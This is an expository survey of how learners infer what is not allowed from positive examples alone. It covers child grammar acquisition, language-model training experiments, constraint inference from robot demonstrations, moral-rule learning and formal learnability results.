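Suppose a child hears 200 ordinary adjectives five times each, and such adjectives come before a noun 30% of the time. The chance that the child never hears a given adjective before a noun is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so this will happen by accident for about 34 of the 200. These accidental gaps would easily outnumber the true exceptions.

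Yang proposes that the child uses positive evidence. *Baker's Paradox II: Stay Positive* (2014), a blog post, reports that a search of 3 million words of speech to children found eleven adjectives made of "a-" and a recognisable stem, such as "asleep", "alive" and "alone". Adjectives like "amazing" and "allergic" also begin with "a" but contain no such stem. Several words in the first group take modifiers that ordinary adjectives don't, as in "wide awake" and "well aware". Phrases such as "into the room" can take similar modifiers, as in "straight into the room", and English speakers don't put these phrases before a noun. A child who notices the resemblance can extend the restriction to "asleep" without wondering why "the asleep child" is missing.

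Yang also objects that comparing everything that competing grammars allow would take an enormous amount of computation, and that learning from absence fails in a case where it should work well. "Say" is among the most common English verbs and always takes the "to" form, yet children still produce "I said her no".

### How many exceptions a rule can survive

Yang's alternative is the Tolerance Principle. If a rule could apply to N words in the child's vocabulary, the child adopts it only if the number of exceptions is no greater than:

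N ÷ ln(N)

For 100 words, ln(100) is 4.605, so the limit is 21.7 and the rule can have at most 21 exceptions. The permitted share of exceptions shrinks as the vocabulary grows. A rule for 10 words can have 4 exceptions, or 40%, while a rule for 1,000 words can have 144, or about 14%.

The formula comes from an assumption about how long it takes to find a word's form in memory. A child without a rule searches a list of all N words, starting with the most common. If the words follow Zipf's law, the average search takes N ÷ H steps, which is close to N ÷ ln(N). A child with a rule first checks the list of exceptions and applies the rule if the word isn't there, so each regular word takes as many steps as there are exceptions. The rule therefore saves time only if there are few enough exceptions.

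A child who finds too many exceptions to a rule looks for a narrower one and applies the same test to it. If no rule passes, the child memorises the individual words, and Yang's *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle* predicts that the child will not generalise beyond them.

Yang tests the limit on the English past tense. Adam's first recorded error with "-ed" was "What dat feeled like?", just before he turned three. By then, he had used 300 verbs in the transcripts, 57 of them irregular. The limit for 300 verbs is 53, so the rule should have narrowly failed. Yang suggests that the transcripts missed some of Adam's regular verbs, which tend to be rarer. This is plausible, but it makes the prediction hard to test precisely with transcripts.

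Yang found 42 verbs in the double-object form in about 5 million words of speech to children. Of these, 38 clearly meant causing somebody to have something. The other 4 are well below the limit of 11 exceptions, so a child can conclude that the form carries this meaning. The child tests separately whether every verb with this meaning allows the form. In that test, verbs the child has never heard in the form count towards the limit, just as known exceptions do. Yang's learner therefore also treats absence as evidence, but it counts missing verbs and ignores how often each one had a chance to appear.

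In *How statistical learning can play well with Universal Grammar*, Pearl finds the principle promising but notes that there is little evidence that children can use it. The main support is a 2016 artificial-language experiment in which children aged five to eight behaved as the principle predicts. There is more evidence that young children can make Bayesian inferences.

### The Bayesian reply

Zipf's law is a serious problem for a learner who treats every missing form as prohibited, but a Bayesian learner gives a form's absence little weight if the form was unlikely to appear anyway. Suppose that "a" accounts for 10% of the uses of nouns like "bathroom". If both forms are allowed, the probability of hearing "the bathroom" five times and never "a bathroom" is 0.59, so hearing this multiplies the odds of a restriction by only 1.7. A low prior for such restrictions easily outweighs that increase.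 The verb model also shows that a learner can use absence as evidence by counting just two forms, without comparing everything two grammars allow.

This protects the learner from false exceptions but doesn't help with rare true ones. If a child hears "asleep" only five times, its absence before nouns is weak evidence, as Yang says. The learner can get stronger evidence by pooling related words. If the child hears each of the eleven "a-" adjectives five times, and none of those 55 uses comes before a noun, the probability of that happening by chance is about 3 in a billion at the 30% rate from the earlier example.

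Pooling works only if the learner has a reason to group the adjectives other than their absence from a position. If they are grouped because they are absent, the absence of the whole group is guaranteed and adds no evidence. The stems and modifiers that Yang identified could supply an independent reason, so this positive evidence may support Bayesian inference rather than replace it.

A form's absence is also much more informative in some contexts than in others. Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg argued in 2011 that people learn to avoid "the asleep man" partly through statistical preemption, which involves repeatedly hearing an alternative, such as "the man who's asleep", where the missing form would have served equally well. *A-adjectives, statistical preemption, and the evidence* (Goldberg and Boyd, 2015) responded to Yang's criticism of this idea. In Bayesian terms, preemption counts only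 the occasions when the missing form was likely to appear. Under a rival idea, entrenchment, every use of a word in other forms counts against the missing one.

Some early errors with "say", such as "I said her no", are compatible with the Bayesian account. "Say" is very common, but the learner needs examples in which it has a recipient, and the transcripts of speech to Adam contain only six. The transcripts cover only part of what he heard, so they don't settle whether such errors are evidence against the account.

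The two accounts make different predictions when the evidence changes in certain ways:

| Change in what the child hears | Hierarchical Bayesian model | Yang's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| "Donate" becomes more frequent, always in the "to" form | The restriction on "donate" becomes stronger | No change, because "donate" is still one verb |
| The vocabulary grows from 10 verbs with 4 exceptions to 100 with 40 | Similar expectations about a new verb, held with more confidence | The child first adopts the rule and then loses it |
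| A pattern with 100 verbs gains a 22nd exception | A slight change | The rule fails |

People tolerate errors more with rare verbs, which favours the Bayesian model. The second prediction would be a particularly good test because the share of exceptions stays constant. The third is harder to test by averaging people's answers because people with different vocabularies would cross the threshold at different times.

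Leong and Linzen's analysis of sentence ratings from 60 English speakers, on a scale from 0 to 100, illustrates the difficulty. Changing an active sentence to the passive lowered the average rating by 61.9 points for verbs of duration such as "last", but by only 8.9 points for ordinary verbs such as "push". Many verbs fell in between, which suggests that acceptability in the passive is a matter of degree. But ratings for "required" in one passive sentence formed two clusters, as if some people had a rule against it and others didn't.

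### What next-word training does with absence

Language models also have to learn exceptions without being told about them. During training, a model predicts the next word in a text, and the training process adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable, which maximises the likelihood of the text. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so raising one must lower others. If "donated" is usually followed by the thing given, a recipient in that position tends to become less probable.

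A model that only counted word sequences would be far too restrictive, because it would give zero probability to every sequence it hadn't seen. Simple counting models avoid this by smoothing, which reserves some probability for unseen sequences. Neural networks represent similar words in similar ways, so training on "gave her the hat" can also make "donated her the hat" more probable. Smoothing and shared representations partly serve as a prior, but researchers can't tell in advance which exceptions a network will learn.

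Leong and Linzen trained five networks on 100 million words each, roughly what an English speaker hears by adolescence. For each verb, they measured the passive drop, which is how much worse a sentence scores in the passive than in the active. The networks' passive drops for 28 verbs correlated at 0.91 with people's. The correlation was 0.68 for a smoothed model that used only sequences of up to three words. On a larger and noisier set of 475 verbs, the networks' correlation was only 0.42.

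### Changing the training text

To find out where these judgments came from, Leong and Linzen changed the training text and trained new networks on it. In one experiment, they made ordinary verbs as rare in the passive as verbs that resist it. "Last" appeared in 723 active and 4 passive sentences, while "drop" appeared in 3,279 active and 1,146 passive ones. They kept 3,253 of the active sentences with "drop" and only 18 of the passive ones, which gave it the same ratio as "last".

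They did this for twelve pairs of verbs, with five networks for each. The passive drop of the altered verb rose every time, by 2 to 4 points on the networks' scale, while those of other verbs did not change significantly. In most pairs, the altered verb was still more acceptable in the passive than the verb it was altered to match, so frequency was only part of the explanation.

Another possible cue is whether the action affects its object, as dropping a cup does and lasting an hour does not. Leong and Linzen put verbs that resist the passive into active sentences in place of ordinary verbs, producing sentences such as one in which a pilot "lasts" a bomb into the water. They removed an equal number of each verb's original active sentences to keep its frequency constant. The average passive drop fell by 1.25 points when they replaced 30% of these sentences and by 2.53 points when they replaced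 70%. "Cost" and "resemble" changed consistently but "last" did not, perhaps because even the larger replacement altered only 9% of its uses.

The last experiment used an invented verb that never appeared in the passive. Leong and Linzen varied the number of active sentences containing it from 0 to 2,000. The verb's passive drop grew with the number of active sentences, as entrenchment predicts. The effect of meaning was barely significant and opposite to the predicted direction, since the passive drop was larger when the verb's objects were strongly affected. Leong and Linzen conclude that frequency and meaning both contribute, but this result weakens the case for meaning.

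The effect of frequency also needs careful interpretation, because the passive drop can grow when the passive becomes less probable or when the active becomes more probable. Scores for sentences with the invented verb rose as it became more familiar, which suggests that the passive drop grew mainly because the active gained probability faster than the passive. The experiment with the verb "drop" is easier to interpret because the number of active sentences hardly changed, but the networks in that experiment also lost direct examples of the passive.

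Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, altered sentences with verbs such as "give". They studied which of two grammatical forms a network prefers, rather than which verbs are exceptions. English speakers usually put the shorter phrase first, so they prefer "gave it to the boy who signed up" to "gave the boy who signed up it". Yao and colleagues trained small networks on about 88 million words and tested them on 2,000 pairs of sentences. In the table, a more negative correlation means a stronger preference for putting the shorter phrase first.

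| Change to the double-object and "to" sentences in training | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | −0.43 |
| Added the alternative form of every sentence | −0.33 |
| Removed them all | −0.24 |
| Also removed other verbs followed by two phrases | −0.22 |
| Replaced every sentence with its alternative form | 0.03 |

The preference remained even when the network had seen almost no examples of either form. To find its source, Yao and colleagues reordered the phrases in all the remaining sentences. The preference persisted when shorter phrases came first throughout the text, and reversed when longer phrases came first and the main word of each phrase came last. A network's preference about a form it has never seen can therefore come from the rest of the language. This complicates any experiment that removes examples of a form and assumes the network then has no preference about it.

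### Whether "made me laugh" rules out "laughed me"

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about preemption in language models. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested 14 models on 120 combinations of verbs and forms. It measured how much less probable the unusual form, such as "donated the library the books", was than the usual one under each model. For Llama-2 7B, an older model from Meta, this gap correlated at 0.79 with human judgments of 80 verbs.

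The gap also correlated more strongly with the usual form's share of the verb's uses (0.72, controlling for the verb's total frequency) than with total frequency (0.24, controlling for the share). Guo and colleagues attribute this to preemption. But the usual form's share also falls whenever the unusual form appears in the training text, so this measure mixes evidence from the competing form with direct evidence for the unusual one.

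Guo and colleagues then trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, further on 5,000 sentences in each of several conditions. Tripling the frequency of the usual form of ten verbs widened the gap by 0.73 bits per word, while tripling that of the unusual form narrowed it by only 0.29. They take this asymmetry as support for preemption, but acknowledge that it might have arisen because the usual forms already dominated the original training text.

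Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) object to the measure in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*. More examples of "donated the books to the library" make that form more probable, which widens the gap even if "donated the library the books" is no less probable than before. They also point out that GPT-2 had learned about these verbs before the extra training.

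Wang and colleagues instead trained networks from scratch on 26 million words of conversation with children, and measured only the probability of the wrong form. They studied six verbs, including "laugh", "cry" and "sleep". If "made me laugh" preempts "laughed me", removing all the "made me laugh" sentences should make "laughed me" more probable. For comparison, they trained other networks on text from which they had removed the same number of other sentences with "laugh", so that the verb was equally frequent in both texts.

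For most of the verbs, the result was the opposite of what preemption predicts. Networks trained without "made me laugh", for example, assigned a lower probability to "laughed me" than networks trained with it. When Wang and colleagues removed such sentences for every verb, 7,452 sentences in all, they found a weak effect in the predicted direction.

They suggest that the networks treated the two forms as related. Verbs such as "boil" appear in both, as in "boiled the water" and "got the water to boil", so a network could learn that a verb found in one form is likely to occur in the other. Consistent with this explanation, the probabilities of the two forms tended to rise or fall together after a network was trained on a sentence like "made me laugh". When Wang and colleagues reanalysed their results with Guo and colleagues' measure, preemption seemed to appear for "go", "laugh" and "sneeze".

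The evidence against preemption for individual verbs is limited. The text contained only 99 relevant sentences with "laugh" and 15 with "smile", so removing them was a small change. When the researchers kept word endings such as "-ed" and split words into smaller pieces, the effects for "sneeze" and "smile" changed direction. The design also can't show whether absence matters in general, because it compares two kinds of evidence that might both count against the wrong form.

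People may depend on preemption more than these networks do. Guo and colleagues cite five experiments from 2025 in which adults and children learned artificial languages, and all five supported preemption. Wang and colleagues suggest that their networks lacked information about the situation. A child who sees somebody tickle a baby and hears "She made the baby laugh" can tell that "She laughed the baby" would have described the same event. A network trained only on the words has to infer that the two forms were competing.

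## Inferring what is forbidden from demonstrations of what is permitted

A robot that learns by watching people gets only positive examples, meaning permitted actions, because people don't demonstrate forbidden ones such as driving into a pedestrian. Every demonstration therefore fits the hypothesis that nothing is forbidden.

The hypotheses here are also nested, because each extra prohibition shrinks the set of permitted behaviours. For example, the routes that avoid both the stairs and the kitchen are a subset of the routes that avoid the stairs. A learner overgeneralises here if it treats forbidden behaviours as permitted.

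The robot has one advantage over a child learning grammar, which is that it often knows what the demonstrator is trying to achieve. It can therefore work out which routes the demonstrator would probably have taken if nothing had been forbidden.

### Scoring a prohibition by the paths it removes

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turns this idea into a method. The learner starts with a model of the task that lacks some prohibitions. For instance, a general model of cars might allow speeds of up to 500 km/h, and the learner must infer from observed driving that a particular road has a limit of 100 km/h.

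The model includes a known reward, which is a number measuring how well a path serves the demonstrator's goal, such as minus the distance travelled. Demonstrators tend to choose paths with high rewards, though not always the best one. If C is a set of prohibitions, and exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x, then:

P(path | C) = exp(reward of the path) ÷ Z(C) if the path obeys C, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) is the sum of exp(reward) over all paths that obey C. Adding a prohibition removes some paths from this sum. If those paths had a total probability of e, each remaining path becomes more probable by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − e).

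The most likely prohibition is therefore the one that removes the most probability from paths nobody took. The learner finds it as follows:

1. Work out the probability of every path under the prohibitions found so far.
2. List the candidate prohibitions. Each one rules out a place, an action or a feature of the surroundings.
3. Discard any candidate that a demonstration breaks.
4. For each of the others, add up the probability of the paths that break it.
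5. Add the candidate with the highest total to the set, and start again.

Glen Chou and colleagues had already looked for better paths that the demonstrator did not take, and inferred that something on those paths must be forbidden. Scobee and Sastry added a way to rank the candidate constraints. Choosing constraints one at a time can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the chosen set removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

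### A detour across a small room

Suppose a robot watches a person cross a room of nine squares, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The person can step up, down, left or right, and never visits a square twice. Each step costs 1, so the reward is minus the number of steps. With no prohibitions, there are eleven possible routes:

| Steps | Number of routes | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
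| 2 | 1 | 0.666 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.090 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.002 |

The person goes up, along the middle row and down again, taking four steps instead of two. They have used all three squares of the middle row, so those squares can't be off limits. That leaves four candidates:

| Square to forbid | Probability it removes | Probability of the detour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom middle | 87.3% | 0.711 |
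| Top middle | 6.4% | 0.096 |
| Top left | 4.0% | 0.094 |
| Top right | 4.0% | 0.094 |

The direct route and six others pass through the bottom middle square. Forbidding that square makes the detour 7.9 times as probable. If three people independently take the detour, the odds that the square is forbidden, rather than that nothing is, rise by a factor of 7.9^3, or about 490.

### Why the learner needs a stopping rule

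Four routes remain once the bottom middle square is forbidden. All but the detour pass through the top middle square, so forbidding that square too raises the detour's probability from 0.711 to 1. Forbidding something that no demonstrator did never lowers the likelihood. Scobee and Sastry point out that, if any combination of prohibitions is allowed, forbidding everything the demonstrators didn't do therefore always gives the highest likelihood. The robot could then only copy what it had seen, like a player who accepts only the numbers already printed.

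They solve this by adding a prohibition only if it improves the fit by a minimum amount. They measure the mismatch between the predicted and observed paths with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When every demonstration follows the same path, this is minus the natural logarithm of that path's probability. In the room, forbidding the bottom middle square reduces the mismatch from 2.41 to 0.34, and forbidding the top middle square reduces it to zero.

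A threshold of 1 would stop the learner after the first prohibition. Scobee and Sastry used 0.1 in their experiments, which would let the learner add the second as well. But if the penalty for each step were 2 instead of 1, the longer routes would be so unattractive that forbidding the top middle square would improve the fit by only 0.05, and the learner would stop before forbidding it. The right threshold therefore depends on how strongly demonstrators care about the reward.

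This measure uses only the proportion of demonstrations that follow each path, so a hundred independent walks along the detour count for no more than one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an alternative that subtracts a fixed penalty for each prohibition, which is equivalent to a prior against it. If each square has a 10% chance of being off limits, the penalty is ln(9), or 2.2. The learner then forbids the bottom middle square after two identical walks and the top middle square after seven. Even if the top middle square is permitted, there is a 9% chance that seven walkers in a row will avoid it.

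### Tests on a simulated grid and with people

Scobee and Sastry tested their method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid, with the start and goal in the bottom corners. From 100 demonstrations, the learner identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden squares. It missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it had been allowed.

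The learner inferred more false prohibitions when the threshold was lower and fewer when it had more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, its predictions could closely match the observed paths even though many of its prohibitions were false.

In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had first estimated the reward from people walking through the same space without the obstacle, so the reward already included any general preference for certain routes. The learner detected the obstacle but also inferred three prohibitions where there was nothing to avoid. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares as forbidden, because those were enough to keep the predicted routes away from the rest. A robot that later had to fetch something from beside the obstacle could therefore plan a route through the unmarked squares.

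### Keeping the whole posterior

A single set of prohibitions doesn't show how sure the learner is of each one. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, instead infer a posterior distribution over the possible constraints. The table applies this idea to the room. Each square that the person didn't use has a 10% prior chance of being off limits.

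| Walks, all taking the detour | Bottom middle is off limits | Top middle is off limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| 7 | >0.999 | 0.41 |
| 10 | >0.999 | 0.56 |

After seven walks, the most probable set of prohibitions includes the top middle square, but the probability that this square is off limits is only 0.41. A robot can use this probability to avoid the square when doing so takes little extra effort, and to ask whether crossing is allowed before giving up on a task that requires it.

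Papadimitriou and colleagues found that their method inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods and led to safer behaviour. It can also learn from fragments of paths and from demonstrations by people who choose poorly.

The posterior can also guide the choice of the next demonstration. Another walk along the bottom of the room that avoids the top middle square multiplies the odds of a prohibition there by only 1.4. The robot could instead ask the person to walk from the top left corner to the top right, since the shortest route crosses the square. A detour would then multiply the odds by 10.4, and if the square is permitted, there is a 90% chance that the person will step on it and so rule out a prohibition. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) applies this kind of active selection to simulated vehicles, including a quadcopter, and to a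 real robot arm. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets users who can't choose the demonstrations check whether they have enough to reach the confidence they want.

### Habits and dislikes that look like prohibitions

All these probabilities assume that the walks are independent. If someone settled on the detour years ago and has taken it ever since, ten of their walks are only as much evidence as one, and the probability that the bottom middle square is off limits falls from almost 1 to 0.48. The person may never have noticed that the direct route was open.

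A careless demonstrator causes the opposite error. Scobee and Sastry's method requires every demonstration to obey the rules, so a single step onto a forbidden square removes that prohibition from the list of candidates. A noise term in the likelihood would prevent this.

An unknown reward makes the inference harder. Suppose the bottom middle square is permitted but wet, and the person dislikes wet shoes as much as five extra steps. The detour then has a probability of 0.680, compared with 0.711 if the square is forbidden. Each walk multiplies the odds of a prohibition by only 1.05, so the robot needs 66 independent walks to reach 20 to 1 from even odds. If the person dislikes wet shoes as much as ten extra steps, the robot needs about 9,600 walks. A prohibition acts like an unlimited dislike, and demonstrations can only show that the dislike is at least a certain size.

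Whether the robot has learned a dislike or a prohibition makes almost no difference while it repeats the same task. But if avoiding the square adds twelve steps, a robot that has learned a dislike worth five steps will cross it, and one that has learned a prohibition will not. Watching people in that situation would also help tell the two apart, since someone with a five-step dislike would take the longer route only about once in 1,100 walks.

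Researchers disagree about how separate inferring constraints needs to be from inferring rewards. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines whether a learner could include the constraints in the reward and use an ordinary algorithm for inferring rewards. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a simplified method performed as well as more complex ones or better. One would expect this if the tests mostly resemble the demonstrated task, where a large enough penalty has the same effect as a prohibition.

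Watching people with different goals also helps distinguish a prohibition from a personal dislike. If three people on different errands all avoid the same square, a single prohibition explains all three detours, whereas personal dislike explains them only if all three people dislike the square. If the prohibition and each person's dislike have a prior probability of 0.1, and the dislikes are independent, the odds favour the prohibition by 0.1 to 0.001, or 100 to 1. The odds are much lower if most people share the dislike, as they do with puddles.

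*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) infers shared constraints from safe demonstrations whose rewards may differ. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) groups similar demonstrations and learns each group's preferences and the constraints common to all groups.

### Generating the paths nobody took

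A real robot's task has too many possible paths to list. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes two established kinds of method for dealing with this. The first uses the mathematical conditions that an optimal path must satisfy. It needs few demonstrations but usually requires an exact model of how the robot moves and a known general form for the constraint. The second can learn complicated constraints without such a model, but the robot typically has to explore and may do something unsafe. Versions that use only recorded data avoid the exploration but still need recordings of behaviour that may have broken the rules.

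Zhang and colleagues combine the two. Using only safe demonstrations, their learner first models how actions change the robot's situation. It then checks whether a small change to each demonstrated path would have raised the reward. If so, something probably blocked that change. The learner also generates nearby paths with higher rewards and treats them as examples of what the constraint forbids. In simulated control tasks, the method recovered constraints more accurately and led to safer behaviour than earlier methods based on recorded data.

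The generated paths take the place of the missing negative examples, but nobody has confirmed that they break a rule. The learner knows only that, by its own calculation, they would have earned a higher reward than the path the demonstrator took. The main version of the method assumes the reward is known, so if that reward is wrong, the learner could conclude that something is forbidden when the demonstrator merely dislikes it.

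### Learning rules from violations

People also learn prohibitions from examples of violations, as when a parent scolds a child for breaking a promise. These are positive examples of what the rule forbids. A rule against breaking your own promises covers fewer cases than one that also forbids letting other people break theirs, so the size principle favours the first rule, which permits more. When the same learner instead watches people obey rules, the principle favours rules that forbid more.

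Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that this could explain why many moral rules forbid causing harm but not allowing it to happen. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) summarises their experiments. Participants saw example violations of an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. When every example described someone causing an outcome, they applied the rule to others who caused similar outcomes, but not to people who merely failed to prevent them. When the examples included failures to prevent an outcome, they applied the rule to those too.

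In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that a single violation was enough to produce the narrow interpretation. A single example is only weak evidence under the size principle. If actions make up half the cases the wider rule covers, one example only doubles the odds of the narrower rule, so the participants probably already expected rules to be about actions.

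Ayars and Nichols suggest that people acquire this expectation from the rules they have already learned, just as someone who has opened several bags of marbles learns what to expect from the next. In their first study, some participants learned three narrow rules, which forbade only producing an outcome, and others learned three wide rules, which also forbade allowing it. Those who learned wide rules were more likely to interpret a new rule as wide. In a second study, this effect was stronger after three wide rules than after one. In a third, people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

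These results show that earlier rules can shift the expectation, but not that children originally acquire it this way. In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, May (2023) reports that adults in recorded conversations often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. This fits the account, but it may also arise because parents have few occasions to scold a child for letting somebody else break a promise.

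May also notes that people often wrong each other through omissions, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, so a theory of moral learning has to explain wide rules as well as narrow ones.

In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested whether people use the same kind of inference to decide whom a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults and 120 children violations of a new rule by members of one of two unfamiliar groups. A rule for one group covers fewer people than a rule for everyone, so the hypotheses are nested. Adults and seven- to eight-year-olds used the statistical evidence to decide whether the rule applied only to the group they had seen. Five- and six-year-olds tended to apply it to everyone regardless of the evidence. Adults and children both chose the wider rule more often than a Bayesian model with equal priors predicted, so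 the expectation that favours narrow rules about actions doesn't seem to extend to narrow groups.

*Learning social rules* raises the separate objection that people can ask what a rule is for. A law that lets men but not women own property looks arbitrary once somebody asks what purpose it serves, even if it fits every example they have seen. A Bayesian learner could reflect this by giving a low prior to rules with no plausible purpose, but it would first need a way to work out a rule's purpose.

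## What can be proved about learning from positive examples alone

Establishing whether a method would succeed on every language of some kind, given enough examples, requires a mathematical proof, because experiments and simulations cover only the categories somebody has tried. E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper introduced identification in the limit, the standard of success that most later work uses. The learner guesses a language after each example, and succeeds if it reaches a correct guess after finitely many examples and never changes it.

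The learner does not have to know that it has succeeded. Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, compare this to being told to turn right at the last intersection without knowing which one that is. A "language" here is any set of strings, and sets of numbers work just as well.

### Gold's adversary

Suppose the candidates are every finite set of multiples of 10, plus the infinite set of all of them. An adversary secretly picks one candidate and shows its members in any order. The adversary may repeat members, but every member has to appear eventually. To defeat a learner, the adversary proceeds as follows:

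1. Show 10 over and over. If the language is {10}, this is a fair presentation of it, so the learner must at some point guess {10}.
2. Once the learner does so, show 20, then keep repeating 10 and 20 until the learner guesses {10, 20}.
3. Add 30 in the same way, then 40, and so on.

If the learner never makes the required guess at some stage, the adversary continues that stage forever, and the learner fails to identify a finite language. If the learner makes the required guess at every stage, the adversary eventually shows every multiple of 10, so the true language is the infinite one, and the learner changes its guess infinitely often. Either way, there is a candidate language that the learner cannot identify.

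The proof doesn't depend on how the learner makes its guesses, so it applies to Bayesian learners too. The size principle even helps the adversary, because it makes a long run of 10s look like strong evidence for {10}.

Regular grammars, one of the simplest kinds, can describe every finite language and many infinite ones, so Gold's result covers them. Adding the single infinite set makes the whole collection impossible to identify. The number of candidates isn't the cause, because without that set there would still be infinitely many, yet the learner could succeed by always guessing exactly the numbers seen so far.

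### Tell-tale sets

Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which collections of languages a learner can identify from positive examples alone. Each language L in the collection must have a tell-tale, a finite set of examples from L such that no other language in the collection both contains the whole set and lies inside L. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can guess L without the risk that the true language is a smaller one inside L.

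The collection "multiples of 1", "multiples of 2", "multiples of 3" and so on meets the tell-tale condition. The single number 10 is a tell-tale for "multiples of 10", because the only other candidates that contain 10 are the multiples of 1, 2 and 5, and each of these includes every multiple of 10 and other numbers too.

Gold's collection cannot be learned from positive examples alone because the infinite language has no tell-tale. Any finite set of multiples of 10 proposed as a tell-tale is itself a candidate language and lies inside the infinite one.

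A learner with tell-tales can go through the candidates in a fixed order and guess the first one that fits every example and whose tell-tale has appeared. Consider any candidate that comes before the true language in this order:

- If it leaves out part of the true language, an example eventually contradicts it.
- If it contains the true language and more, its tell-tale cannot appear in full. Otherwise the true language would contain that tell-tale and lie inside the candidate, which the definition forbids.

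The learner therefore eventually stops guessing the earlier candidates and settles on the true language once that language's tell-tale has appeared. If the learner is a computer program, it also needs a procedure for finding the tell-tales.

Every finite list of languages passes Angluin's test, but there may be no fixed number of examples that is enough to identify the right one. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the example of two candidates, all strings and all strings of even length. If the language is all strings, an adversary can show any number of even-length strings before the first odd-length one. With random examples, the learner could at least calculate how unlikely such a run would be.

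### What the subset principle costs

The subset principle also prevents a learner from guessing too large a language, since it forbids any hypothesis when a narrower one fits the examples. In 2005, Janet Dean Fodor and William Sakas found two drawbacks to the principle that are easy to overlook.

The learner has to know which languages contain which others. For context-free grammars this is undecidable, meaning no program can decide it correctly for every pair of grammars. Some linguists suppose that a child only chooses among a finite number of settings, which would make the question answerable in principle, but 30 yes-or-no settings give more than a billion grammars to compare.

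The second problem is that a learner who processes sentences one at a time, without remembering earlier ones, can only adopt the smallest language that fits the current sentence. In the collection of multiples, it would guess "multiples of 20" after seeing 20 and "multiples of 30" after seeing 30, although 20 is not a multiple of 30. It would never settle on "multiples of 10". Likewise, a child who had learned the passive would have to give it up on hearing "Go to sleep", if some possible language includes that sentence but has no passives.

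The learner could avoid this by remembering which grammars the examples have contradicted. It could also work through a list of languages and remember only its place, but the list would have to put every language before the larger ones that contain it.

A Bayesian learner has neither problem in principle. Its posterior carries forward the evidence from earlier examples, so the probability of "multiples of 30" stays at zero once 20 has appeared. It also compares likelihoods instead of checking whether one language contains another. But it needs the probability of each example under each hypothesis, and Gold's adversary does not draw examples from a probability distribution.

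### When the examples are random

If examples are drawn at random from the true language, the adversary's misleading sequence is very unlikely to occur by chance. Suppose the language is all the multiples of 10, and each draw has a one-half chance of being 10. The probability of a thousand 10s in a row is about 1 in 10^301. Misleading sequences still exist, but a theorem can exclude them if their total probability is zero.

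Angluin proved in 1988 that if examples are drawn at random but the probabilities are unrestricted, a learner can identify with probability 1 only the collections that Gold's learner could identify. The frequencies of the members could fall so steeply that random draws resemble the adversary's schedule, with a very long run of 10s, then a much longer run of 10s and 20s, and so on. The positive results below all depend on restricting the possible probabilities in some way.

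Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, showed that a Bayesian learner can identify a probabilistic context-free grammar from positive examples alone. Each candidate grammar has probabilities for its rules, so it assigns a probability to every sentence. The learner starts with a prior over the grammars, sees sentences drawn independently from the true one, and chooses the grammar with the highest posterior. As sentences accumulate, the probability that this grammar is equivalent to the true one approaches 1. Two grammars are equivalent if they give every sentence the same probability, in which case no data can distinguish them.

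There are infinitely many grammars, but the learner can find the best one with a finite search. It checks grammars in order of decreasing prior and scores each one by multiplying its prior by its likelihood. A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so the learner can stop once the remaining priors are all lower than the best score so far.

The search is finite but quickly becomes enormous. Suppose the best grammar gives each sentence a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each extra bit in a grammar's description halves its prior. After ten sentences, the learner has to consider grammars up to about 100 bits longer than the best one, and there can be 10^30 of those. Horning warned that it is not enough to show that each computation is finite, and he studied ways to discard unsuitable grammars early.

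### How much error to expect

A guarantee about the limit doesn't tell the learner how wrong it is likely to be after a hundred examples. Muggleton derived a bound for this. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that a case drawn from the background distribution belongs to the hypothesis or to the true concept but not to both. After m positive examples, the expected error is at most:

(2.33 + 2 ln m) ÷ m

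If the learner instead sees m random cases with labels, some positive and some negative, the bound is (1.51 + 2 ln m) ÷ m. The two are nearly the same:

| Examples | Bound with positive examples only | Bound with positive and negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.115 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.0021 | 0.0020 |

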